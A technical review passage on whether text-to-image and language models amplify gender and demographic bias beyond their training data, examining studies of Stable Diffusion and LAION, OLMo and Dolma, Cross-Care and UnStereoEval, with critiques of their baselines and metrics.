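Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, is one of the few models for which researchers have made that estimate carefully. Its developers trained versions 1.4 and 1.5 on the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images and captions, which has 2.3 billion pairs. Anyone could look up the captions that mention an engineer, see who was in the pictures, and compare them with the engineers that the model draws. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar did this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They then prompted the model with captions from its training data, which text benchmarks rarely do.

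### How the study measured amplification

The researchers chose 62 occupations and put each into four template prompts: "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling", and "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work". They generated 500 images for every occupation and prompt. They also randomly sampled 500 training images per occupation from LAION images whose captions contained the occupation's name.

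The researchers kept only images with a single face and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify the person as male or female. They dropped any image for which CLIP's confidence was below 90 per cent. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP's classification matched the majority's for 98 per cent of them.

Let $G$ be the percentage of women in the generated images of an occupation and $T$ the percentage in its training images. Amplification is the change in distance from an even split:

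$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Women made up 20.6 per cent of engineers in the training images and 2.6 per cent of those that version 1.4 generated for the first prompt, so $A=47.4-29.4=18.0$ points.

The formula makes little sense for an occupation that leans male in the data and female in the output, or the reverse, so the researchers left such occupations out of their averages. Based on their published percentages, this excluded 14 of the 62 occupations for the first prompt. Surgeons went from 30 per cent women in the training images to 83 per cent in the generated ones, and supervisors from 65 per cent to 18. The share of women changed by an average of 30 percentage points in the 14 excluded occupations, compared with 12 in the 48 that remained. The averages below therefore leave out many of the largest differences between the model and its data.

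### Choosing closer training images

At first the model seemed to amplify bias greatly, by 12.57 points on average. But Seshadri and colleagues noticed that 59.5 per cent of the training captions revealed the person's gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, and that many described clothes, activities and places. The prompts did neither, so the researchers kept the prompts and generated images fixed and changed which training images they counted.

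| Training images counted | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt | Average of all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with the occupation in the caption | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| Only those whose captions don't state gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Only those whose captions most resemble the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

The figures are points of amplification for version 1.4. Version 1.5 gave similar results, falling from 12.07 to 3.59.

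To find similar captions, the researchers used a program that represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and picked the 500 captions whose numbers were closest to those of each prompt. This also helped with words that have several meanings. A randomly chosen caption containing "president" might be about the head of a cricket board or a local business association. The captions closest to the prompts were mostly about heads of state, which is also what the model drew.

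The two restrictions together removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder was statistically significant for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts but not for the other two. Small changes in the prompt also had large effects on individual occupations. Women made up 29 per cent of attorneys in the training images. They made up 9 per cent of the model's attorneys with the "portrait" prompt and 65 per cent with "at work", so no single figure for the training data could match both.

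### Why captions and neutral prompts describe different people

People often leave out what their readers would assume anyway. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) uses this principle to explain why captions seldom give the number of objects in a picture. Seshadri and colleagues found something similar for gender. Captions stated the gender of 68 per cent of female mechanics but only 30 per cent of male ones. Across all occupations, the more women there were in the training images, the less often captions specified that someone was a woman (a correlation of −0.46).

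The effect on the baseline follows from Bayes' rule. Let $f$ be the share of women among mechanics in the training images, and let $r_w$ and $r_m$ be the shares of women and men whose captions state their gender. With $f=0.176$, the share of women among captions that *don't* state gender is

$$\frac{f(1-r_w)}{f(1-r_w)+(1-f)(1-r_m)}=\frac{0.176\times0.32}{0.176\times0.32+0.824\times0.70}\approx 0.089.$$

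The same calculation for captions that do state gender gives about 33 per cent. A model that had learned both patterns perfectly would draw women for about 9 per cent of prompts that just say "mechanic". Compared with the overall 17.6 per cent, it would appear to have halved the share of women. The actual model drew only 1.6 per cent women with the "face" prompt. Using the 9 per cent baseline instead of the overall figure reduces its measured amplification from 16.0 points to about 7.3.

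The paper opens with engineers as an example of the same effect. In this example, women make up 25 per cent of the training images overall, 40 per cent of those whose captions state gender and 10 per cent of those whose captions don't. Women also make up 10 per cent of the engineers the model generates, exactly matching the images whose captions don't state gender. In the detailed results, only version 1.5 with the "face" prompt came close to that figure, at 10.6 per cent. In the other seven combinations of version and prompt, women made up between 0 and 2.6 per cent of engineers, fewer than even the better baseline would predict.

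The "paradox" in the study's title refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups. Here the groups are captions that state gender and captions that don't. The model can reproduce the data within each group and still appear to amplify bias, because the neutral prompts all belong to the second group while the baseline includes both. In the earlier notation for a matched comparison, the difference between the groups is part of $D(P)-D(Q)$, the error from using the wrong contexts. Seshadri and colleagues found that this error can be larger than the effect a researcher is trying to measure.

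### Giving the model its own captions

Restricting the training images can only reduce the mismatch between training and generation. To remove it entirely, the researchers used the original random captions, word for word, as prompts. They generated ten images for each caption and compared them with the image that originally accompanied it. Average amplification was 0.68 points.

Because the prompts come from the training data, the generated images can be compared with a baseline of the original images for the same captions. The result is strong evidence that the first estimate of 12.57 points came mostly from comparing unlike texts.

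The 0.68 figure also understates amplification, because more than half of the captions stated gender, as in "female mechanic". For these, the model only had to follow the instruction, and it drew the right gender 98.4 per cent of the time, so they provide almost no evidence of what it does when it has to choose. For the captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. This figure is more informative, though even some of those captions hint at gender, for instance by mentioning a beard.

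Both figures are small but significantly above zero. The researchers call the experiment a lower bound on amplification, since no other choice of prompts would match the training data as closely. It should also be the easiest test for a model, because the model was trained to produce images that fit these captions. The model may even have memorised some of the images. The study doesn't control for this, but a researcher could do so by repeating the test with captions and images from the same source that weren't used in training.

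Stable Diffusion converts prompts into numbers using CLIP, a text encoder whose developers did not publish its training data. If CLIP had already learned to associate "engineer" with men, the association could affect the images without appearing anywhere in LAION. The study therefore compares the model with most of its training data but not all of it.

Users' prompts don't resemble the web captions the model was trained on. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "a photo of the face of an engineer" will get a man about 97% of the time, whatever the right baseline is. To reduce the mismatch, Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which might reduce the skew more effectively than changing the learning method.

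### Evidence from other image models

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the caption experiment on a newer image model. Several studies have examined parts of the problem, and they mostly support the view that learning itself adds little bias, while the image generation procedure can add more.

Image models that take no prompts avoid mismatched prompts. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on photographs of celebrities and generated 10,000 faces. For fairly clear-cut attributes, including gender, eyeglasses and hats, the frequencies in the generated images differed from those in the real ones by an average of 0.71 points. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as smiling or looking young, the difference was 3.25 points. Many faces are close to the classifier's dividing line for these attributes,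 so a slight change in the images can move many of them across it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found no serious memorisation. Their models were much simpler than Stable Diffusion, but the small shift for gender agrees with the caption experiment.

Prompted models usually rely on guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the program compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets with known skews. The same models produced less bias than the data contained when guidance was weak, and more when it was strong. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of lawyers and changed only the number of steps, the share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent.

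Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the two sources of bias with a formula. Let $Q^w$ be a group's share of the images at guidance strength $w$, $Q^{\mathrm{ref}}$ its share at a reference strength, and $T$ the target share:

$$Q^w-T=\underbrace{Q^w-Q^{\mathrm{ref}}}_{\text{guidance bias}}+\underbrace{Q^{\mathrm{ref}}-T}_{\text{model bias}}$$

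In a test of the "face" prompt with 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's images of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points across five guidance strengths. Stronger guidance in this recent model generally favoured whichever gender was already in the majority, more often when the majority was men. Seshadri and colleagues used a single guidance strength, so guidance could account for some of the amplification they couldn't explain.

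However, Kim and colleagues mainly use an even split as the target, so their "model bias" includes any bias that the model copied from its data. Other work on newer models has the same limitation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) finds that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium underrepresents women by 20.4 points relative to American labour statistics, compared with 27.1 for version 1.5. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) also uses the American workforce as its baseline for the Flux and Stable Diffusion models. As with BERT's pronouns, a comparison with labour statistics can't separate copied bias from added bias. Roos and colleagues make this objection to earlier work on images, but they chose not to estimate a LAION baseline for lawyers, because doing so properly would have required the elaborate matching that Seshadri and colleagues carried out.

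*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the training data. It labels the apparent gender of people throughout an earlier LAION collection of 400 million images. For more than 2,000 social categories, it then compares the share of women in the training images with the share in images from Stable Diffusion. A straight line fitted to these shares explained 64 per cent of the variation between categories for version 1.1 and 63 per cent for version 1.4.

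The result shows that simple counts predict fairly well which categories will lean male or female. It doesn't show that about 64 per cent of the model's bias comes from the data and the rest from the model. A model that doubled every skew could also fit a straight line perfectly, so this statistic can't distinguish copying from amplification. Girrbach and colleagues also compared a template, "A picture of a [category]", with all captions containing the word, which is the mismatch that inflated the first estimate in the caption study. Some of the unexplained 36 per cent may come from that mismatch.

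### What the same test would need for text

Running this test on a language model would require a public training corpus and a base model trained on it. The prompts would be openings from that corpus, and the original endings would be the baseline. Researchers would first have to decide where to cut the text, because a sentence, unlike a caption and its image, has no natural boundary between input and output. If a passage begins "Maria, an engineer at the plant, said that", the name reveals the gender just as "female mechanic" does. Researchers would have to remove such openings or report them separately, and cut the other passages before the first mention of gender.

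The endings are also harder to score than photographs. A writer can describe an engineer for several paragraphs without revealing their gender, so the test needs a "not stated" category. Counting pronouns would miss some endings in which other cues make the gender clear. When Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender they specified, 15.9 per cent of the stories were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. They instead used a language model to identify gender, and its answer matched the specified gender in 90.5 per cent of stories.

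Writers may mention gender for different reasons than people who caption photographs. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested whether people mention gender when it is surprising, as they mention a banana's colour only when it isn't yellow. They counted phrases like "female carpenter" and "male nurse" in Reddit comments and Wikipedia. How often writers mentioned gender barely correlated with how strongly an occupation leaned towards either gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for occupations with more women (a correlation of 0.49), and this was true of both "female" and "male".

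This seems to conflict with the results for captions, but the two studies had different evidence. A photograph shows the gender of a mechanic whose caption says only "mechanic". Text lacks that information, so Ju and colleagues used labour statistics and assumed that the people in the text had the same gender mix as the workforce. Captions also reveal gender through names, which Ju and colleagues did not count. Still, their results are a good reason not to apply a correction from captions to text, because leaving out sentences that state gender could move a text baseline in either direction.

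Ju and colleagues also ran a test close to the one described here, giving Llama 2 the title and first 256 words of Wikipedia articles and asking it to write the rest. Real openings of that length keep the two texts similar in subject. But 256 words about a person usually reveal their gender, so the test needs shorter openings to measure what gender the model assumes.

In a text test, the method of choosing words would need as much care as guidance does in an image test. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) found that a model's probabilities amplified gender bias by an average of 3.2 per cent, less than its single most likely predictions did. A text test should therefore use the probabilities directly or sample endings from them.

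Finally, the researchers would need one set of openings from the training text, $P_{\text{seen}}$, and another from the same sources that the model never saw, $P_{\text{new}}$. The quantity

$$\left[M(P_{\text{new}})-D(P_{\text{new}})\right]-\left[M(P_{\text{seen}})-D(P_{\text{seen}})\right]$$

would show how much of a good match depends on having seen the exact text. There is some theoretical reason to expect a small difference. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) argues that when a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training distribution, amplification stays within a limit. That condition is itself a conjecture, and the first results for text are less reassuring: *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that the base model OLMo 7B significantly amplifies the gender bias in its training data.

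## OLMo and Dolma: counting the training text and comparing it with the output

The study of OLMo 7B counted how often women and men appear with each occupation in the training data and in the model's output, then subtracted one count from the other. This is the most direct method available for text. It is older than OLMo, and an early use of it on much smaller models gave a different answer.

### An early attempt with small models

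Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained one small model on each of three collections: Penn Treebank (mostly news), WikiText-2 (from Wikipedia), and 1% of the sentences in a set of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories. Each model then generated about a million words.

For every word $w$, apart from gendered words and very common ones, they looked at the ten words on either side and compared how often $w$ occurs near female words ($f$) and near male words ($m$):

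$$\mathrm{bias}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid f)}{P(w\mid m)}$$

A positive score means that the word keeps more female company. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a word's score in the output from its score in the training text:

$$\mathrm{bias}_{\text{output}}(w)=\beta\,\mathrm{bias}_{\text{training}}(w)+c$$

A slope $\beta$ above 1 would mean that the model exaggerates the associations it learned.

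| Training text | Average size of score, training text | Average size of score, output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

On average the output was less biased than the training text, but some individual words became more biased. "Crying", for example, rose from 0.28 to 0.70 in the news stories. Bordia and Bowman describe their evidence on amplification as mixed.

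Chance probably explains much of the mixture. For Penn Treebank, the scores in the output were spread almost as widely as those in the training text (standard deviations of 0.91 and 1.00), but with a slope of 0.40, the training scores explain only about a fifth of the variance in the output scores. The rest must be either associations that the model introduced or noise from small counts. The published word lists suggest noise. In the WikiText-2 output, "Boston", "Edward", "Henry", "idea" and "university" all score exactly −1.06, which is unlikely unless each appeared near only a few gendered words.

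Noise also makes the slopes hard to interpret. If a word occurs three times near "she" and once near "he" in the training text, a model that generalises well should not learn a strong association from that. A slope below 1 may therefore mean only that the model did not reproduce chance imbalances in a small corpus.

### How the OLMo study worked

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues had far more text to work with in *How far can bias go?*. They studied OLMo 7B, which Ai2 trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from its public corpus Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it and counted gendered words, such as "she" and "father", in the sentences that named the occupation.

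They compared the sample with three versions of the model, called base, SFT and Instruct. Ai2 made SFT by training the base model on example instructions and answers, then made Instruct by training SFT further on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. For each occupation, each version received 23 prompts (13 neutral, five flattering and five unflattering) and generated 50 responses to each prompt under each of four decoding settings. That comes to about a million responses per version.

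The researchers labelled a response female if all its gendered words were female, and male if all were male. They discarded responses that contained both kinds or neither.

Their stereotype score measures how far the split between women and men is from even. If $f_o$ is the female share for occupation $o$, and $O$ is the set of occupations, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left|f_o-\tfrac12\right|.$$

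The score is 0 if every occupation is evenly split between genders and 0.5 if every occupation belongs entirely to one gender. A score of 0.25 corresponds to a typical split of 75 to 25.

| Text | Stereotype score | Change in women's share from Dolma, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.35 | −8.52 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.53 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.12 |

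In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations lean female. Homemaker has the strongest female lean, at 84.8 per cent. The base model's output followed the same pattern across occupations but contained even fewer women, and Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model significantly amplified the bias in its data.

### How post-training reversed the skew

The stereotype score is the same for Dolma and Instruct, but Dolma leans male and Instruct mostly leans female. The score does not reflect this difference because it ignores direction. In architecture and engineering, the published figures imply that women's share rose from about 19 per cent in Dolma to about 70 per cent in Instruct's output. In construction, it rose only from about 13 per cent to roughly a quarter. Post-training moved most occupations towards women, many of them past 50 per cent, but the jobs people most associate with men moved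 least.

The post-training data only partly explain this. In the instruction examples used for SFT, 61 per cent of the gendered associations were male, a milder skew than Dolma's. Training on them could plausibly bring a model closer to balance, but that less easily explains a female majority in the life sciences. The data for individual sectors fit no better. Installation and repair leaned slightly female in the examples (52 per cent), yet the SFT model mentioned women less often in that sector than Dolma does.

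The preference data offer a better explanation. Both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned male, but the rejected ones leaned further, with an average imbalance of 20.4 per cent against 12.8. Preference tuning makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so the model learns from the difference between them, which here favours women. The method has no mechanism for stopping this shift at an even split. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers caused the shift, but testing this would require tuning a second model on pairs balanced for gender.

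The change between the base model and SFT is not purely an effect of post-training, because the two received different prompts. The base model completed openings such as "The [occupation] works", while the tuned versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]." A request for a specific person invites a name and a biography, unlike an unfinished sentence about someone's working day. SFT and Instruct received the same prompts, so the further rise of about 17 points between them is much safer to attribute to training.

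It also fits the rise in female characters that Gadhia and colleagues found at each stage of OLMo 3's post-training. Women made up a larger share of the characters in OLMo 3's stories than of the American workforce in most occupations, except those that men heavily dominate.

### Whether the base model really amplified the bias

The claim of amplification depends on the base model's 8.52-point fall. Several features of the counting could produce such a fall even if OLMo had copied Dolma perfectly.

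One is the rule for discarding mixed responses. Suppose every response mentions two people, and each is independently a woman with probability $p=0.25$. Among the responses that survive, the female share is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}=\frac{0.0625}{0.0625+0.5625}=0.10.$$

The rule alone would reduce 25 per cent to 10 per cent. Real responses often refer to only one person, so the actual effect must be smaller, but an effect about half as large would account for the whole result. The paper describes no such rule for the training sentences. Even if the researchers applied one, it would probably have less effect there, because a single sentence is less likely than a whole response to mention both a man and a woman.

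A second problem is that a gendered word near an occupation may refer to someone else. Suppose that 5 per cent of the builders described in Dolma are women, but that three in ten gendered words in those sentences refer to clients, spouses and passers-by, of whom 35 per cent are women. The count would then put women at $0.7\times5+0.3\times35=14$ per cent of builders. A model that accurately described 5 per cent of builders as women would seem to have cut their share from 14 per cent to 5. This could explain the large falls in installation and transport better than the fall of 12.59 points among healthcare practitioners, where women's share in Dolma was fairly close to half.

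Some of the search terms don't always refer to occupations. The list includes "fisher" and "baker", which are also surnames, as well as "model", "comic" and "fitter". The farming, fishing and forestry sector had the largest fall (15.70 points) and consists of only three terms: "fisher", "gardener" and "ranger".

The prompts also contain less detail than the training sentences. Most introduce a worker without a name, a history or a workplace, whereas web text usually includes some of these. With Stable Diffusion, a similar mismatch accounted for most of the apparent amplification.

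A sizeable shift in women's share from decoding or prompt type could explain little of the variance, because most of the variance comes from differences between occupations. So the figure Thaler and colleagues cite as evidence that their result is robust, less than 3 per cent for decoding and prompt type together, doesn't rule out such a shift. One of their four decoding settings was a temperature of 0.7. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.25 and "he" 0.75, that setting reduces the female share to about 17 per cent, a drop of 8 points. If women's share varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, which seems a reasonable guess, a drop of that size in one of the four settings would explain only 2.9 per cent of the variance. Averaged over the four settings, it would still account for 2 of the 8.52 points. The published averages don't separate plain sampling, the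 fairest comparison with Dolma, from the other three settings.

The study is good evidence that OLMo 7B learned from Dolma which jobs to assign to men, but weak evidence that training made the skew worse. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by repeating the caption experiment with passages from Dolma, if they applied the same labels and discarding rule to the original endings as to OLMo's. Dolma is public, so anyone with enough computing power can do this.

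### Which words to count

Even simple counts of a corpus can support opposite conclusions. In *ROBBIE*, Meta's comparison of bias tests, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) searched four collections often included in training data. The table gives the percentage of documents in each collection that contain a given word.

| Collection | "He", "him" etc. | "She", "her" etc. | "Male" | "Female" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
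| Common Crawl | 47.9 | 26.6 | 2.70 | 3.49 |
| OpenWebText2 | 52.5 | 23.6 | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| English Wikipedia | 39.5 | 14.4 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Hacker News | 27.3 | 7.2 | 1.05 | 0.94 |

Pronoun counts show that all four collections contain much more writing about men than about women, but in three of them "female" is a more common adjective than "male". Esiobu and colleagues suggest that this is an example of markedness, in which writers specify "female" because they assume that male is the default. Someone who counted only the adjectives would wrongly conclude that the web contains more writing about women.

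They also asked whether models are more biased on subjects where group terms differ more in frequency, and found no clear relation. The test is very weak because it covers only four subjects (gender, race, religion and age) and two chatbots, DialoGPT and BlenderBot 2.0. The researchers also acknowledge that the four text collections do not match the chatbots' training data. DialoGPT learned from Reddit conversations, which none of the four contains. Searches for colour words such as "white" also match text about paint, not just people.

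### Comparing a model with its corpus and with the world

Medicine allows a further comparison, with actual disease rates in different groups, because health agencies publish them. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 89 diseases occur near terms for racial and gender groups in The Pile, a public corpus of 825 GB. The Pythia and Mamba model families were trained on The Pile alone, so the researchers could compare each model with its training text.

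They put each disease and group into ten templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by the scores the model gave them. They compared these rankings with those in The Pile, using a window of 250 tokens. For the 15 diseases with suitable data, they also compared them with American survey figures. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures the agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

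Models of every size showed almost no agreement with the survey figures. They usually agreed better with The Pile, especially about gender, but still not well. White people were the most often mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases in The Pile, while the models often ranked Black people first. Indigenous people were second-lowest for 86 diseases in The Pile, but the models ranked Hispanic people second-lowest for almost all diseases. Models did no better on diseases that The Pile mentions often, and larger models matched its gender counts less closely than smaller ones. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's introduction that the models' scores align with the differences in the data.

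The counting method is probably responsible for part of this poor agreement, which is therefore not enough to show that the models add a lot of bias of their own. Chen and colleagues tried software that could distinguish "white" in "white patient" from "white" in "white blood cell", but it was too slow for a corpus of this size, so they didn't use it. Their counts also include pairs of words up to 250 tokens apart, which may be unrelated. In addition, the templates test the models on a kind of sentence that is probably rare in The Pile.

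The comparison with real disease rates has a different flaw. The survey gives the rate of a disease *within* each group, $P(\text{disease}\mid\text{group})$. A sentence about who the patients "usually" are concerns the share of patients who belong to each group, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{group}\mid\text{disease})\propto P(\text{disease}\mid\text{group})\,P(\text{group}).$$

Suppose a disease affects 12 per cent of Indigenous Americans, who make up 1 per cent of the population, and 8 per cent of white Americans, who make up 60 per cent. Despite the lower rate, there would be 40 times as many white patients. A well-informed model should therefore rank the sentence about white patients higher, but the benchmark would count that as an error. This makes the low score for race poor evidence that the models lack medical knowledge. The low score for gender is more worrying, because there are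 about as many men as women.

Chen and colleagues also tested models whose training data they could not inspect. In English, every tuned version of Llama 2 70B that they tried favoured women over men more than the base model did, a shift in the same direction as in OLMo. None of the tuning methods brought the model closer to real disease rates. Llama and Mistral models tended to favour women when prompted in Chinese and men when prompted in French, and no single count of an English corpus could explain both tendencies.

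### When the training text is secret

When a developer keeps its training corpus secret, researchers usually count terms in a public corpus that should resemble it. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counts mentions of diseases and demographic groups in RedPajama, following the design of an earlier study of GPT-4. But RedPajama was built to imitate the training data of Meta's LLaMA, not OpenAI's GPT-4. A skew that appears in both GPT-4 and RedPajama may simply reflect the web. If the two differ, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model or the choice of corpus is responsible.

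Developers could help by publishing statistics about their training data, without releasing any text. Google's pronoun counts for the training data of its model PaLM, cited by Esiobu and colleagues, show that 30 per cent of the items contained "he" or a related form and 14 per cent contained "she" or a related form. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the corpus of that name, lists the adjectives most associated with each demographic group and the average sentiment of the words around it. Such tables take little work to produce. A table of the pronouns that follow each occupation would be more useful, because it would be much closer to $D(P)$.

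The European Union's AI Act requires less detail than this. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the European Commission's template, companies name the main public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10 per cent. They give the amount of data only in broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For material licensed from rights holders, they only have to state that they have such licences and what type of data the licences cover.

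A summary could therefore name a newspaper that a company scraped, but record the company's licence with Reddit only as a "yes". Nobody can calculate a skew from such entries. A researcher could still use the list of domains to choose a better substitute, by collecting public pages from the same sites instead of relying on a corpus built to resemble another company's.

The alternative is to study models whose training text is open. Most downloadable models, including the leading Chinese ones, come without it. Among the exceptions available in 2026, OLMo 3 is especially useful because Ai2 released both its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, and its post-training data. The Swiss model Apertus comes with the means to reconstruct its corpus. The Common Pile contains 8 TB of public-domain and openly licensed text, and its makers trained the Comma models on it. The original Pile is harder to obtain in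 full, because its hosts removed a collection of pirated books in 2023 after a complaint.

These corpora differ in ways that matter for bias. Text that is free of copyright restrictions includes many old books and government documents, which may portray men and women quite differently from ordinary web pages, so a result from Comma may not hold for a commercial chatbot. With an open corpus, researchers can also count words before they test a model and use the counts to choose sentences whose wording favours neither gender.

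## UnStereoEval: test sentences without gender-linked words

If a model learned its gender bias from words that occur mostly near "he" or mostly near "she" in its training text, the bias should fade in sentences without such words. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, tested this idea on 28 models with their UnStereoEval method. The bias did not fade, and they suggest that the bias "may not be a simple pretraining data effect". But their definition of a neutral word does not account for how much more often "he" appears than "she" in the training text.

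### Choosing the sentences

The researchers counted how often each word occurs near "he" and near "she" in the Pile, using windows of ten words and leaving out very common words. They then turned the counts into pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure from the RedditBias audit of how much more often two words occur together than by chance. The gender score of a word $w$ is the difference between its two PMIs:

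$$\delta(w)=\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{she})-\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{he})$$

A positive score means a link with "she". By this count "dormitory" and "baths" lean slightly female, and "decision" and "motivational" slightly male. A sentence passes the filter if even its most gendered word has a score close to zero:

$$\max_i|\delta(w_i)|\le\eta$$

The researchers tried thresholds $\eta$ of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5.

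They first applied the filter to WinoBias and Winogender, two older sets of sentences about people in various occupations. With a threshold of 0.65, only 409 of 1,586 WinoBias sentences and 107 of 240 Winogender sentences passed, so they had ChatGPT write new ones. They chose 500 words with scores between −0.263 and 0.263, and asked for sentences that used each word with "he" and, separately, with "she", in three sets limited to 5, 10 and 20 words. They swapped the pronouns to make the other half of each pair, as in "She painted a perfect square" and "He painted a perfect square". ChatGPT then removed pairs in which either version seemed unlikely, and the word filter removed any that were still too gendered. Six computer scientists checked 100 pairs from each set and on average judged 97 per cent of them neutral.

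The fairness score is the share of pairs for which neither version is more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. For a set $D$ of pairs with a female version $s_F$ and a male version $s_M$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s_F,s_M)\in D}\mathbf 1\!\left[\,\left|\log_{10}p(s_F)-\log_{10}p(s_M)\right|\le 0.217\,\right].$$

### Results for the 28 models

The table shows some of the results with a threshold of 0.65. The lean is the percentage of pairs for which the model preferred "she" minus the percentage for which it preferred "he".

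| Model | Neutral pairs, 5-word set | Lean, 5-word set | Lean, 20-word set | Lean, WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 18% | −61 | −31 | −62 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated data | 13% | +56 | +38 | −77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 12% | +62 | +46 | −55 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated data | 19% | −10 | +18 | −71 |
| GPT-J 6B | 41% | +12 | +25 | −55 |
| OPT 6.7B | 29% | −49 | −5 | −68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | −27 | +5 | −69 |
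| MPT 30B | 9% | +56 | +35 | −74 |
| OLMo 7B | 17% | +46 | +44 | −72 |

On the five-word set, the models treated between 9 and 41 per cent of pairs as neutral. The paper gives this range for all its benchmarks, but the filtered Winogender scores run from 3 to 44 per cent. Fairness did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Removing duplicate documents from the training data raised Pythia's score at some sizes and lowered it at others.

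Applying the filter at a threshold of 0.65 changed no model's score on the five-word set by more than 1.33 points. This is not very surprising, because ChatGPT had built these sentences around neutral words and 84 per cent of them passed the filter. On Winogender, where the filter removed more than half of the sentences, 23 of the 28 models became fairer, and the average gain across all 28 was about 5 points. Gendered words may therefore have had some effect there, but the evidence is weak, since a score based on 107 sentences has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The paper reports a standard error of about 0.7 points, apparently because it used the size of the five-word set for every benchmark.

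On both older benchmarks, all 28 models preferred "he", by margins of 30 to 94 points. On the new sentences many preferred "she".

### Why a perfect copy of the text would fail

AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), a summary by Belem for general readers, explains that the chosen words "should not co-occur more often with one gendered pronoun over the other". The word score does not guarantee this. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that a difference between two PMIs simplifies to

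$$\delta(w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{she})}{p(w\mid\text{he})}.$$

The overall frequencies of the two pronouns cancel. In their count of Wikipedia, for example, "nurse" scored 1.32 in natural logarithms, which means that it was 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one. This is a statement about which words appear near a given pronoun. A model that has to choose a pronoun needs the reverse, the probability of each pronoun given the words. By Bayes' rule, with natural logarithms,

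$$\frac{p(\text{she}\mid w)}{p(\text{he}\mid w)}=e^{\delta(w)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}.$$

Suppose a corpus contains "he" 3 million times and "she" 1 million times, and that the word "square" occurs near one in a thousand of each. The score for "square" is zero, even though it occurs 3,000 times near "he" and 1,000 times near "she". A model that copied this corpus perfectly would make "he" three times as probable as "she" and fail the test, which allows a ratio of at most 1.65.

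The real ratio is close to this. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how models handle people's stated pronouns, gives counts of 161.9 million for "he" and 68.0 million for "she" in the Pile, or 2.4 to 1. It describes these as word counts in one place and document counts in another, and some of the "he" count may be Spanish, in which "he" is a form of "to have". The ratio was 2.9 to 1 in OpenWebText but only 1.6 to 1 in C4, so a model that reproduced C4's ratio would narrowly pass.

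The filter removes some words it should keep. In a corpus where "he" is 2.4 times as common as "she", a word that occurs equally often near both has a score of $\ln 2.4\approx0.88$. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that score exceeds all three thresholds.

The rule for sentences has a similar gap, because it limits each word but not their combined effect. A sentence could pass the filter with one word scored −0.65, which by itself makes "he" 1.9 times as probable, more than the fairness score allows. A sentence with five words scored −0.2 would also pass, though together they would make "he" about 2.7 times as probable if their effects are independent.

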